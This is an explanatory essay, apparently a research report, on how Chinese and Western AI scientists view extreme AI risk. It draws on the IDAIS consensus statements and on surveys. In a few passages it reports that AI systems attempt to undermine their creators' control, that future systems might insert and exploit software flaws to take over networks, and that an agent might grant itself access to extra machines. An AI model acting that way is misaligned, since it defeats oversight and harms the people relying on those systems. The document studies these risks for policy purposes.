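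The Venice participants also asked for research on verification, because governments might not believe each other's assurances. One idea was to build mechanisms into AI chips that could reveal how the chips had been used. The participants wanted states to treat AI safety as an area of scientific cooperation, separate from the wider competition over AI capabilities, and to prepare a joint plan for severe incidents.

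The Shanghai meeting focused on deception. The participants said in their statement that "some AI systems today already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI notes that earlier statements had described this danger mostly as a future one. Concordia also sees growing consensus among leading experts on extreme risks, though its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement.

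The Shanghai participants called for rigorous testing and monitoring by developers, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. The Ditchley participants had already asked for "sufficient human control" in 2023, although Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* described the Shanghai statement as the first global call to keep AI under human control.

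In London the participants predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity, including terrorists, criminals and lone individuals, would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year. They said AI had lowered the skill an attacker needed and increased the damage a skilled attacker could do. They expected biological misuse to follow, though more slowly, because AI systems already outperformed experts with doctorates on some tasks relevant to designing pathogens.

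Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the full statement in English and Chinese. On cyberattacks, the participants wanted governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. Trusted defenders would get early access to the model to fix the weaknesses it found. The participants also wanted developers to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and they wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids.

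### Did the statements become more specific?

The forecasts became much more specific. Earlier ones used phrases such as "in the coming decades" and "within our lifetimes", which are almost impossible to disprove. Anyone can check a later one in April 2027 by seeing whether minor criminals have acquired state-level tools for cyberattacks. The description of the danger also became more specific, moving from systems that might one day escape control to particular behaviour that researchers had already observed.

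Participants at the Ditchley and Beijing meetings asked for a third of research spending to go to safety. In Venice they asked instead for independent research funds that would grow to a "significant fraction" of global spending on AI research. The London statement contains no spending target. The one-third share is the only numerical requirement in the four statements, and none of them sets the level of computing power or capability at which a model would have to be registered or tested.

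Some obligations also became weaker. The Ditchley participants wanted developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators during training as well as before release. At the later Venice meeting, participants said that states "could" require independent approval before further training of models above the early-warning thresholds. The London participants were firmer about law and wanted a legal compact on testing and delayed release rather than voluntary commitments alone.

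Several words in the five red lines are open to interpretation. For example, an AI agent running a company's computers might give itself access to more machines to finish a task sooner. Whether it has "unduly" increased its power depends on what its owners would have allowed, and regulators could reasonably disagree about that. "Substantially", "consistently" and "serious" raise the same difficulty. Chinese and Western scientists can therefore agree on the wording of the red lines without agreeing on which systems they would forbid.

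The word "existential" appears in the earlier Ditchley and Beijing statements but not in the later Venice and London ones. The Venice participants still wrote of catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity, so the omission doesn't show that anyone had changed their mind. However, the later texts would be easier to sign for someone who thinks AI could kill many people but doubts that it could end humanity.

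### Why London concentrated on misuse

Loss of control was central in Shanghai. Nine months later, the London participants mentioned it only at the end, where they said current cyberattacks should serve as a warning about it and other broader risks. Some participants may have become less worried about it, events may have made misuse more urgent, or misuse may have been easier to agree on.

There is little evidence of a retreat. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) records that all four founders signed, and the text retains the warning about loss of control. The official Chinese translation uses *shikong* for loss of control and applies the word to increasingly autonomous AI systems, which rules out its looser meanings in Chinese. Earlier statements had also covered misuse. The Ditchley participants listed it first among the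 dangers, and two of the five Beijing red lines concern weapons and cyberattacks. Earlier IDAIS meetings also had their own themes, such as enforcement in Venice and deception in Shanghai.

Recent events explain the urgency better. On 7 April 2026, ten days before the London meeting, Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit unknown security vulnerabilities (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). The London participants wrote that AI could now find such vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. But a meeting of this size takes longer than ten days to arrange, so the announcement probably influenced the wording more than the choice of theme.

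The London text also appears to seek common ground. It is addressed to states, asks them to recognise a "common threat", and defines the attackers as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, which both China and the United States have reason to fear. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks, by contrast, applied to every AI system, including those run by governments. A rule against states attacking each other with AI would have been far more contentious, and the London participants did not propose one.

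Chinese institutions close to the state were already willing to discuss misuse. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, the head of the state-affiliated think tank CAICT warned that people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI. In July 2026, three months after the London meeting, the chair's statement of that year's conference named frontier AI as a threat to critical infrastructure. The London statement therefore most likely focused on misuse because the danger had become more urgent and because governments could also agree on the subject. The statement is good evidence that its signatories share a view of misuse, but it adds little to what earlier statements had shown about loss of control.

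### Reports that record disagreement

A consensus statement leaves out whatever its authors could not agree on. Chinese and Western scientists have also worked together on longer documents that describe the disagreements.

The largest of these joint efforts is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. It summarises the research on general-purpose AI for governments. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel (International AI Safety Report, 2026). China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the panel for the 2025 edition. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are among the senior advisers to the 2026 edition.

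Bengio and colleagues describe opposing views on loss of control in the report, so a sceptic can help write or review it without giving up their own view. Yao's and Zhang's involvement is therefore weaker evidence of their own concern than their signatures on IDAIS statements. It does suggest that they accept a common account of the evidence, including which questions remain open. In Haas's terms, this is closer to shared standards for judging evidence than to a shared policy.

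*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a narrower subject, priorities for technical research. Its authors include at least four people from Chinese institutions who had signed or would soon sign an IDAIS statement: HongJiang Zhang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; Xu Wei of Tsinghua; Lu Chaochao of Shanghai AI Laboratory; and Brian Tse. Several Western authors, including Robert Trager of Oxford, are also IDAIS signatories, so the document is not independent confirmation of what IDAIS found.

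*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, but still includes assessing that risk among its priorities. These positions are compatible, because a scientist who puts the probability at 1 percent and one who puts it at 30 percent may both want experiments that could show who is right. The sceptic might even see the research as a way to show that the fear is exaggerated.

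*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) again has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control, and it arranges research priorities by policy area. One contributor is Hu Naying of CAICT, who had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. CAICT advises the government and helps to set technical standards, so Hu is closer to officials than most professors are.

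*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, is closer to an IDAIS statement. Its 25 authors include all four IDAIS founders, as well as Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gao Qiqi, a Chinese political scientist who later signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, it warns that once autonomous systems pursue undesirable goals, "we may be unable to keep them in check". Malicious people could give systems such goals, or the goals could arise by accident. The paper also warns that future systems might insert security flaws into software they help write, then exploit those flaws to take over communications, banking or military networks.

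"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" proposed if-then commitments, in which a company specifies in advance the safety measures it will take if a model shows certain dangerous capabilities. These resemble the early-warning thresholds that IDAIS participants adopted in Venice four months later. The paper also called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, as IDAIS participants had at Ditchley and in Beijing. It acknowledged that researchers in general lacked consensus on how to manage extreme risks, but its Chinese and Western authors agreed on these proposals.

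### What a negotiated text can show

A statement that needs every participant's consent can only make claims that even the least worried participant accepts. If three scientists at Ditchley put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 2, 10 and 40 percent, all three could sign a sentence saying that AI "may" pose an existential risk, though none could honestly sign one that called a catastrophe more likely than not. The published sentence would not show that the highest estimate was twenty times the lowest.

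The Venice statement says that experts expect AI to match and surpass human intelligence in the coming decades, and that many believe this will happen "imminently". A Chinese scientist who expects such systems in 2050 and a Western one who expects them in 2027 could both have signed it. Because it concludes that states should prepare regardless of the timescale, the signatories could recommend the same measures without agreeing on a date.

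The wording sometimes differs between the English and Chinese versions. The English Ditchley statement says that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, but the Chinese version uses 将 (*jiang*), which normally means "will". The London statement says in English that trillions of dollars and millions of lives were at stake, while the official Chinese translation says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These are probably translation errors, since they do not consistently make the danger larger or smaller. Because of such differences, an argument about shared beliefs should not rest on a single word.

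The Chinese versions make it less likely that the signatories signed only to please Western colleagues, though they can't show what the signatories would say in private. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) told Chinese readers that misuse or loss of control could have catastrophic consequences for all humanity. The institute, which Ya-Qin Zhang founded, published the full London statement in Chinese two years later.

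The choice of participants limits the evidence more than translation does. Four scientists who already feared extreme risks founded the series, and organisations devoted to AI safety have run it. Gao Wen, who described AGI as a distant possibility, signed none of the first four statements. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and has long dismissed fears that AI threatens human existence, did not sign them either. A statement by Bengio, Hinton, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang shows that worried people in China and the West can agree with one another, but LeCun and Gao might agree just as well.

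Organisers can influence a statement's text as well as its guest list. Five of the 31 signatories of the Venice statement worked for the Safe AI Forum or FAR.AI. The statement relies on ideas that were already common among Western safety researchers, such as safety cases and responsible scaling policies, which tie a company's safety measures to its models' capabilities. Chinese participants may have adopted these ideas because they found them convincing or because nobody had brought an alternative draft. But the ideas were not entirely foreign to them, since Zhou Bowen had proposed a similar arrangement of yellow warning lines and red lines at the World AI Conference in July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting.

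Defenders of the dialogues can reply that the statements go well beyond general concern. Agreeing that AI should be safe is easier than asking for compulsory registration, outside audits, the loss of market access and a third of research spending. Someone who privately thought the risk negligible would have good reason to refuse, because these measures would be expensive and would slow the field. By the reasoning used for open statements, asking for such demanding measures should reduce the share of unworried people who sign by more than it reduces the share of worried ones, which makes each signature stronger evidence of concern.

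This reply works well for the founders, who have repeated such demands for years and published them under their own names in *Science*. It also works fairly well for people from companies. In Beijing, Li Hang of ByteDance and Zhang Peng, who headed the model developer Zhipu, called for spending and restrictions that would have applied to their own employers. Sam Bowman of Anthropic did something similar by signing the Venice statement.

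Signing a demand places little burden on a signatory unless governments adopt it, even if adoption would be burdensome. Signing these statements did not oblige any company to change its budget, and people who expect a proposal to fail can support it with little risk to themselves. A participant might also accept a paragraph on audits that he thinks excessive in return for one on international cooperation that he values.

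The plan by Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, for a "fully self-training" model may conflict with a red line that its chief executive, Zhang Peng, endorsed in 2024. He signed the Beijing statement against AI systems that improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. Tang Jie, the company's chief scientist, signed the Venice statement, which called on developers to show that their systems would not cross that line. Human approval alone might make the plan consistent with the example on the Red Lines appeal's website, but the Beijing rule also requires human assistance. If Z.ai means that people will take no part in the training, its plan would break that rule.

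## Surveys carried out in China

Surveys can reach researchers who have not been invited to sign a statement or attend a dialogue. Three surveys, from 2021, 2023 and 2024, touch on what people in China think about catastrophic risk from AI, but none used a random sample of AI researchers.

The earliest survey is also the most relevant. In 2021, Zeng Yi and his colleague Kang Sun asked people whether very advanced AI would endanger humanity, and they published the results in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023). The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, which Zeng founded, surveyed opinion on the pause letter in 2023. Corvino and Li surveyed students at China's two most prestigious universities for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024).

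| Survey | Dates | Valid answers | Recruitment | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun | 18 May to 14 July 2021 | 1,032 | Public link, WeChat groups, invitations through professional societies | About 298 (29%) |
| Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence | Up to 4 April 2023 | 566 | Online questionnaire | About 70 people working on large models, plus other AI researchers |
| Corvino and Li | 18 to 20 April 2024 | 1,028 | Online forums open only to students | Not reported |

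### Existential risk from "Strong AI"

Zeng and Sun used "Strong AI" (强人工智能) for both systems that match humans in every aspect of intelligence and systems that surpass them. Their online survey had 13 optional questions, and they shared the link through WeChat, China's main messaging app. AI scholars gave 14.15 percent of the valid answers, and people in AI research and development another 14.73 percent. The largest share, 38.47 percent, came from people with jobs outside AI, the natural sciences and the humanities.

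Overall, 68.41 percent said that Strong AI poses an existential risk, and 77.13 percent said that people should develop it. These shares add up to about 146 percent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 45 percent of respondents held both views. Believing that Strong AI poses an existential risk therefore did not reliably mean opposing its development. The two views can be consistent, since someone might think the risk is small or preventable, or that the benefits justify it. About 69 percent also said that Strong AI and humans could coexist harmoniously.

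People in AI fields were less convinced of the danger than others, so their figure was below 68.41 percent. They were also more optimistic about developing Strong AI.

The sample included 63 people with academic honours, such as fellowships of China's national AI, computing and automation societies. These societies and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence passed on the invitations, and Huang Tiejun, who later signed the pause letter, helped with the outreach. In this group 72.13 percent saw an existential risk. It is tempting to conclude that eminent scientists worried more than everyone else, but the group is too small. The percentage fits 44 of 61 answers, while the group's other percentages fit 62, so one or two people apparently skipped questions. Even if these people had been a random sample, the usual 95 percent margin of error would be:

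1.96 × √(0.7213 × 0.2787 ÷ 61) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points

The true share could then be anywhere from about 61 to 83 percent, which includes the overall figure of 68.41 percent. The formula also accounts only for chance, not for how people came to the survey. Someone who opens a questionnaire about Strong AI from an AI ethics centre is probably more interested in the subject than most engineers.

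Zeng and Sun also asked when Strong AI would arrive. The most popular answer was 2050, followed by "after 2120". They conclude that Chinese scholars may expect it somewhat later than scholars abroad, because 89.08 percent of their respondents chose "after 2120" or an earlier date, whereas an earlier survey outside China put the 90 percent mark at around 2109. This comparison doesn't work because the 89.08 percent includes everyone who picked any date, even the open-ended "after 2120", so it means only that about 11 percent picked none. Corvino and Li later misread the same figure as meaning that around 90 percent expected Strong AI only after 2120.

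The answers also date from an earlier period of AI research, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Zeng and Sun asked the respondents with honours which animal's intelligence autonomous AI could match by 2030. About 21 percent said a fruit fly's at most, and only three people (4.84 percent) said a human's.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Someone who says yes, Strong AI poses an existential risk, has not said how probable a catastrophe is or how soon it might come. The question concerns a system that does not exist, so the respondent can set aside whether anyone will ever build it. An estimate of the danger by a given date has two parts:

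chance of catastrophe by 2050 = chance that Strong AI exists by 2050 × chance that it then causes a catastrophe by 2050

Two hypothetical respondents might both think that Strong AI, if it existed by 2050, would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by then. If one puts the chance of Strong AI by 2050 at 80 percent and the other at 5 percent, their estimates of the danger are 8 percent and 0.5 percent. Both would answer yes, although the first estimate is sixteen times the second. The first respondent has reason to change careers because of the danger, while the second might reasonably leave the problem to the next generation.

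People also differ over how likely an outcome must be before they call it a risk. A scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent might say that AI poses a risk because the stakes are so high, while one who puts it at 5 percent might disagree because they take "poses a risk" to mean something likelier. The second scientist would then count as unconcerned despite giving the higher estimate.

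A yes/no format also doesn't show how many people are undecided. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found that many respondents to American polls choose a middle answer when they can, including 37 percent in one recent poll. If a similar share of Zeng and Sun's respondents were undecided, the 68.41 percent would include many people who were only leaning towards yes.

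The survey supports only the claim that in 2021, well before most of the statements and dialogues, many educated people in China were familiar with the idea that advanced AI could threaten human existence, and that most of those who answered accepted it in principle.

### The people building large models in 2023

The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's pause survey is the only one of the three with separate figures for people who work on large models. Support for pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 was just over 24 percent both in this group and among other AI researchers, compared with 27 percent among all respondents.

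Opposition to the pause differed more, at 45.71 percent among people working on large models and 30.57 percent among all respondents. The 45.71 percent figure is consistent with 32 of 70 people, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points, so the difference is probably real within this sample. It is also unsurprising, since the pause would apply to their own work. However, 81.43 percent of the same group (57 of 70) wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model used in social services.

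Zeng also led this survey. In an interview with Shen (2023), he called a six-month pause necessary but too short to prepare for the risks. If his contacts were more likely to take part, the survey may overestimate support for the pause among Chinese researchers generally. But two-thirds of respondents did not back any pause, so his views clearly didn't determine the result.

The written comments show that opponents of the pause had quite different beliefs about AI. Some thought large models would do more good than harm. Others thought the pause was unrealistic, or for show. A third group thought the models were overrated, doubted they would lead to real intelligence, and considered the fears about them meaningless. Only this last group rejected the premise of the letter. Someone who thought a pause would fail because companies would cheat might have been as frightened of AI as any signatory.

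### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

Corvino and Li found much less fear of extinction. Only 17.32 percent of the students agreed that AI could threaten the human race, while 63.71 percent disagreed and the rest were neutral or uncertain. The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked AI last in a similar poll.

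The drop from 68 percent in 2021 to 17 percent in 2024 doesn't show that concern collapsed, because Zeng and Sun asked a mixed group about a system at least as capable as humans, while Corvino and Li asked students about "machines with AI". Only half of the students thought that AI would ever be more intelligent than humans. The others might have answered differently if the question had told them to assume that it would be.

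The 17 percent is also hard to interpret because the published question was about how worried the students were that AI could eventually threaten humanity, but Corvino and Li report the answers as agreement or disagreement that it could. A student who thought the danger real but remote might not be worried, so the 63.71 percent may include people who accept that AI could cause extinction.

The students' other answers suggest that they didn't dismiss existential risk from AI. When they ranked the risks of AI, 26.64 percent put surveillance and loss of privacy first, more than chose any other risk. Existential risk came second, ahead of misinformation and inequality. A student could think that nuclear war is more likely than AI to cause extinction and still think that extinction is the worst thing AI could cause.

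Of the students surveyed, 60.7 percent disagreed with the statement that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". Most of them probably meant that cooperation is necessary, but a student who expected AI to be unsafe in any case would also have disagreed. Far fewer students feared a threat to humanity, so many of those who disagreed must have been thinking of more ordinary kinds of safety.

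The two surveys' results on a pause are hard to compare because they offered different answers. In the student survey, 35.16 percent supported a six-month worldwide pause and 43.29 percent opposed it. Respondents to the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's survey a year earlier were almost evenly split, but 30 percent of them chose another answer, that a pause would not work. The students had only a scale from agreement to disagreement, so those who thought a pause futile probably opposed it or chose the middle. The figures are therefore not evidence that opposition had grown.

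These students came from two universities and, as far as the published results show, from any subject, so they can't be treated as AI researchers. Still, Chinese laboratories rely heavily on doctoral students, and these universities are an obvious place to recruit them. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang both work at Tsinghua, but by April 2024 their warnings had evidently not persuaded most students there and at Peking University. Tsinghua students reported more familiarity with AI than those at Peking University and were even less inclined to think that it would surpass human intelligence.

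### Translation, payment and acceptable answers

Some English terms have no settled Chinese equivalent. Corvino and Li translated "transformative AI" as "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能) because a literal translation would not have worked. But in English, transformative AI usually means systems that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, while frontier AI means the most advanced models of the day. A student in 2024 could easily have taken the Chinese phrase to mean a good chatbot, which is much less frightening than transformative AI.

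Written answers are no easier to interpret. When Zeng and Sun's respondents described the risks of Strong AI in their own words, their most common worry was that it would be uncontrollable. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) notes that Chinese literature has no established definition of "loss of control" in AI, and that writers generally treat it as anything short of control. Some of the survey's respondents said they meant the destruction or enslavement of humanity, but others may have meant software that behaves unpredictably.

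In the student survey, Corvino and Li paid each student a random sum between 3 and 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80) and collected WeChat IDs to do so. This stopped bots and repeat answers from the same account, but it also meant that students who had been promised anonymity handed over something that could identify them. A cautious student had no way to check whether the researchers linked names to answers.

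Corvino and Li acknowledge that fear of the security services can lead people to give acceptable answers instead of honest ones, and that they could do little to control for this. They regard the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States as the most political. The students' answers to both matched the government's preferences, with 85.3 percent, for example, wanting the government to regulate AI. The students may have been careful, or they may have agreed with the policy. Polls in the United States have also found majorities for regulation.

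More students chose surveillance as their greatest worry than any other risk, which is one sign that their caution was limited. The Chinese state runs an enormous surveillance system, so students trying hard to please the authorities had reason to choose something else. They may have been thinking of surveillance by companies rather than the state, so this is only modest reassurance.

It is also unclear which answer about extinction would have been politically safe. The government has promoted AI as a source of economic growth, which might discourage pessimistic answers. But MIRI points out that Xi Jinping has since called for preventing loss of control, so today a respondent who expressed that fear could be repeating the official line. Support for slowing AI is more politically sensitive. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Beijing has dismissed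 some AI warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Preference falsification could therefore increase reported concern about the danger and reduce reported support for a pause. Both pressures were weaker in 2021, which is one advantage of Zeng and Sun's otherwise dated survey.

All three Chinese surveys relied on direct questions, so it is unknown how many respondents, if any, concealed their views. Pollsters can estimate concealment with a list experiment. Half the sample sees three harmless statements, and the other half sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "AI could wipe out humanity". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so no individual has to admit to the sensitive view. If the first half agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 1.9, about 30 percent of people hold that view. Comparing this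 figure with the share of a similar sample who express the view when asked directly would show how many conceal it. List experiments are less precise than direct questions. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error would be roughly 10 percentage points, against 2 or 3 for a direct question.

### The gap since 2024

Searches in Chinese and English found no 2025 or 2026 survey of AI researchers in China on catastrophic risk. One may exist, but in 2024 Corvino and Li described public survey data on Chinese attitudes to AI as rare. International studies with few Asian participants are a poor substitute. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, only 17 of the 211 experts who gave a region were from Asia.

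Polls of the Chinese public are more common, and journalists often cite them as evidence that China is relaxed about AI. In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in an Asterisk essay, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans. The essay argues that such questions cannot distinguish enthusiasm from the fear of being left behind by a technology that people think is inevitable. These polls are also a poor measure of researchers' views, because hardly any of the respondents build AI systems and because whether AI does more good than harm is a different question from whether it could cause a catastrophe. For example, most of Zeng and Sun's respondents wanted Strong AI developed, and most also thought it was an existential risk.

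The most recent figures from people in China who build large models come from about 70 of them surveyed in spring 2023, when the question was whether to pause at GPT-4. The lack of newer data matters most for the debate over slowing down, in which Chinese researchers have recently pushed back against Altman and Amodei.

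## International surveys that include Chinese and other Asian researchers

Two large international surveys come closer to comparing Chinese and Western researchers than surveys of people in China alone. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues in October 2023, and a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed a broader group of researchers in the summer of 2024. Neither team designed its survey to compare China with the West, but both reached some researchers who had studied in Asia or worked in China.

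### The AI Impacts survey and the figure for Asia

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey by AI Impacts, which tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. AI Impacts emailed 20,066 people, offered almost all of them $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15 percent) responded.

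Near the end of the survey, each respondent gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the question to see how much the wording affected the answers.

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
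| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median answer was 10 percent among respondents with a first degree from Asia and 5 percent among those who had studied in North America or Europe.

This AI Impacts survey is the closest thing to a direct comparison between Chinese and Western researchers. It recruited people from every region in the same way, asked them the same questions in the same few weeks, and collected probabilities instead of yes or no answers. All the respondents had published recently, so most were probably working scientists who had never signed an international statement. Exceptions among those who agreed to be named include Yoshua Bengio and a Xianyuan Zhan, presumably the Tsinghua researcher who signed the extinction statement.

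The regional figure is still weak evidence about China, because Asia also includes India, Japan, South Korea and many other countries. Suppose 100 respondents had studied in Asia, 50 of them in China. If 20 of those 50 and 32 of the other 50 gave at least 10 percent, then 52 of the 100 did, and the median for Asia would be at least 10 percent. Yet most respondents who had studied in China would have given a lower figure.

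The Asian median also includes answers from people who now work in the West. They may have adopted their Western colleagues' worries, in which case the 10 percent figure would partly reflect Western opinion.

A fairly small difference in opinion can also double the median, because people tend to give round numbers. In the survey as a whole, 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent when asked about losing control of AI, so the median was 10 percent. With one of the other versions of the question, 41.2 percent gave at least 10 percent and the median was 5 percent. A difference of about ten percentage points in the share who gave at least 10 percent was therefore enough to double the median. Grace and colleagues give no margin of error for the regional medians, and splitting the sample of 2,778 by both wording and region leaves much smaller groups.

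Another question in the survey, which nearly everyone answered, asked respondents to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 percent in every region. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 15 percent to extremely good outcomes, against 10 percent in North America, and 10 percent to outcomes that were bad on balance, against 15 percent. More people answered this question than any one version of the extinction question, so the survey is not strong evidence that researchers from Asia are more pessimistic, but it is some evidence against the idea that they are much less worried than Western researchers.

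Respondents who had studied in Asia also expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents did. In 2021, Zeng and Sun had concluded the opposite about Chinese scholars, but their comparison was faulty, and ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. Expecting powerful AI sooner could partly explain a higher estimate of the danger, since people may think there is less time to make it safe.

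Non-response is unlikely to have created the regional difference, though it could have distorted it. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, though people in Asia were 84 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a perfectly representative sample would therefore show slightly more concern. That is reasonable for the worldwide figure, but the comparison between regions depends more on whether worried people in Asia were more likely to respond than unworried people there, which can't be determined from the response rates.

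### The University College London survey

The UCL team asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 written answers, 3.4 percent concerned existential risk (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by other misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

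The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020. It reports a 7.6 percent response rate, based on the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. The analysis included only 4,260 responses, or 4.3 percent of the people contacted, which is probably why AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4 percent.

Unlike AI Impacts, the UCL team asked where people worked. Of the 3,765 respondents who named a country, 8 percent worked in China, which is about 300 people. If 3 percent of them named existential risk, that would be:

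300 × 0.03 = 9 people

The figure of nine is projected from the worldwide rate, not counted from answers given in China. Chance alone could easily put the number anywhere from 3 to 15, or 1 to 5 percent of the group. Concern in China could therefore be half the worldwide level, or one and a half times as high, without the survey showing a clear difference.

The 300 are also an unusual group, because the questionnaire was only in English and everyone invited had published in English. Britain accounted for 11 percent of respondents, more than China, although China almost certainly has far more AI researchers. About two-thirds of respondents worked in the United States, Britain or the European Union, so the 3 percent is mostly a Western result.

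It also measures priorities. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of ending humanity might still write "misinformation", because it is already happening. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0 percent of answers and disempowerment for 1.0 percent. Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 8.4 percent of answers, since one answer could belong to several categories.

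The malicious use category may include some fears of catastrophe. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus, for example, would probably have been counted there. Few respondents gave specific examples, according to Karanam, so nobody can tell how many had a catastrophe in mind rather than fraud.

### Disagreement among researchers worldwide

Individual researchers' estimates vary far more than the regional medians, which are 5 and 10 percent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the most general version of the AI Impacts question. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Knowing where a researcher studied would therefore barely help predict their estimate.

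Respondents also disagreed about remedies. AI Impacts asked 675 of them which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. The Chinese researchers who have recently argued against slowing down therefore hold a view that was already common among researchers worldwide in 2023. Respondents agreed more about safety research, which 70 percent wanted society to give higher priority.

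In the UCL survey, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. About 5 percent of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Respondents therefore seem to disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about what AI will be able to do.

Highly cited researchers were about as worried as respondents overall in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Among all respondents, 57.8 percent put at least a 5 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 56.3 percent of those with more than 10,000 citations. The share was lower, at 48 percent, among people who had spent at least twenty years in their field. If the same pattern holds in China, fame does not explain why the famous scientists who sign warnings are worried,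 and many equally distinguished colleagues probably disagree with them.

### Does asking about extinction inflate the answers?

Critics of the AI Impacts survey argue that its questions encourage alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that some questions require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

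Dietterich's objection applies to the question about long-run effects, where respondents had to assume that such machines will exist. The three extinction questions did not require that assumption, and two of them still produced a median of 5 percent, the same as the long-run question. Van Erven's criticism is harder to answer, because two people who both write 10 percent may be imagining entirely different events. AI Impacts accepts that it is unclear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment.

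O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all because, they argue, it treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. She also argues in the *FAQ* that worried people did not dominate the sample. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Half the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction. Among people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate was still 5 percent.

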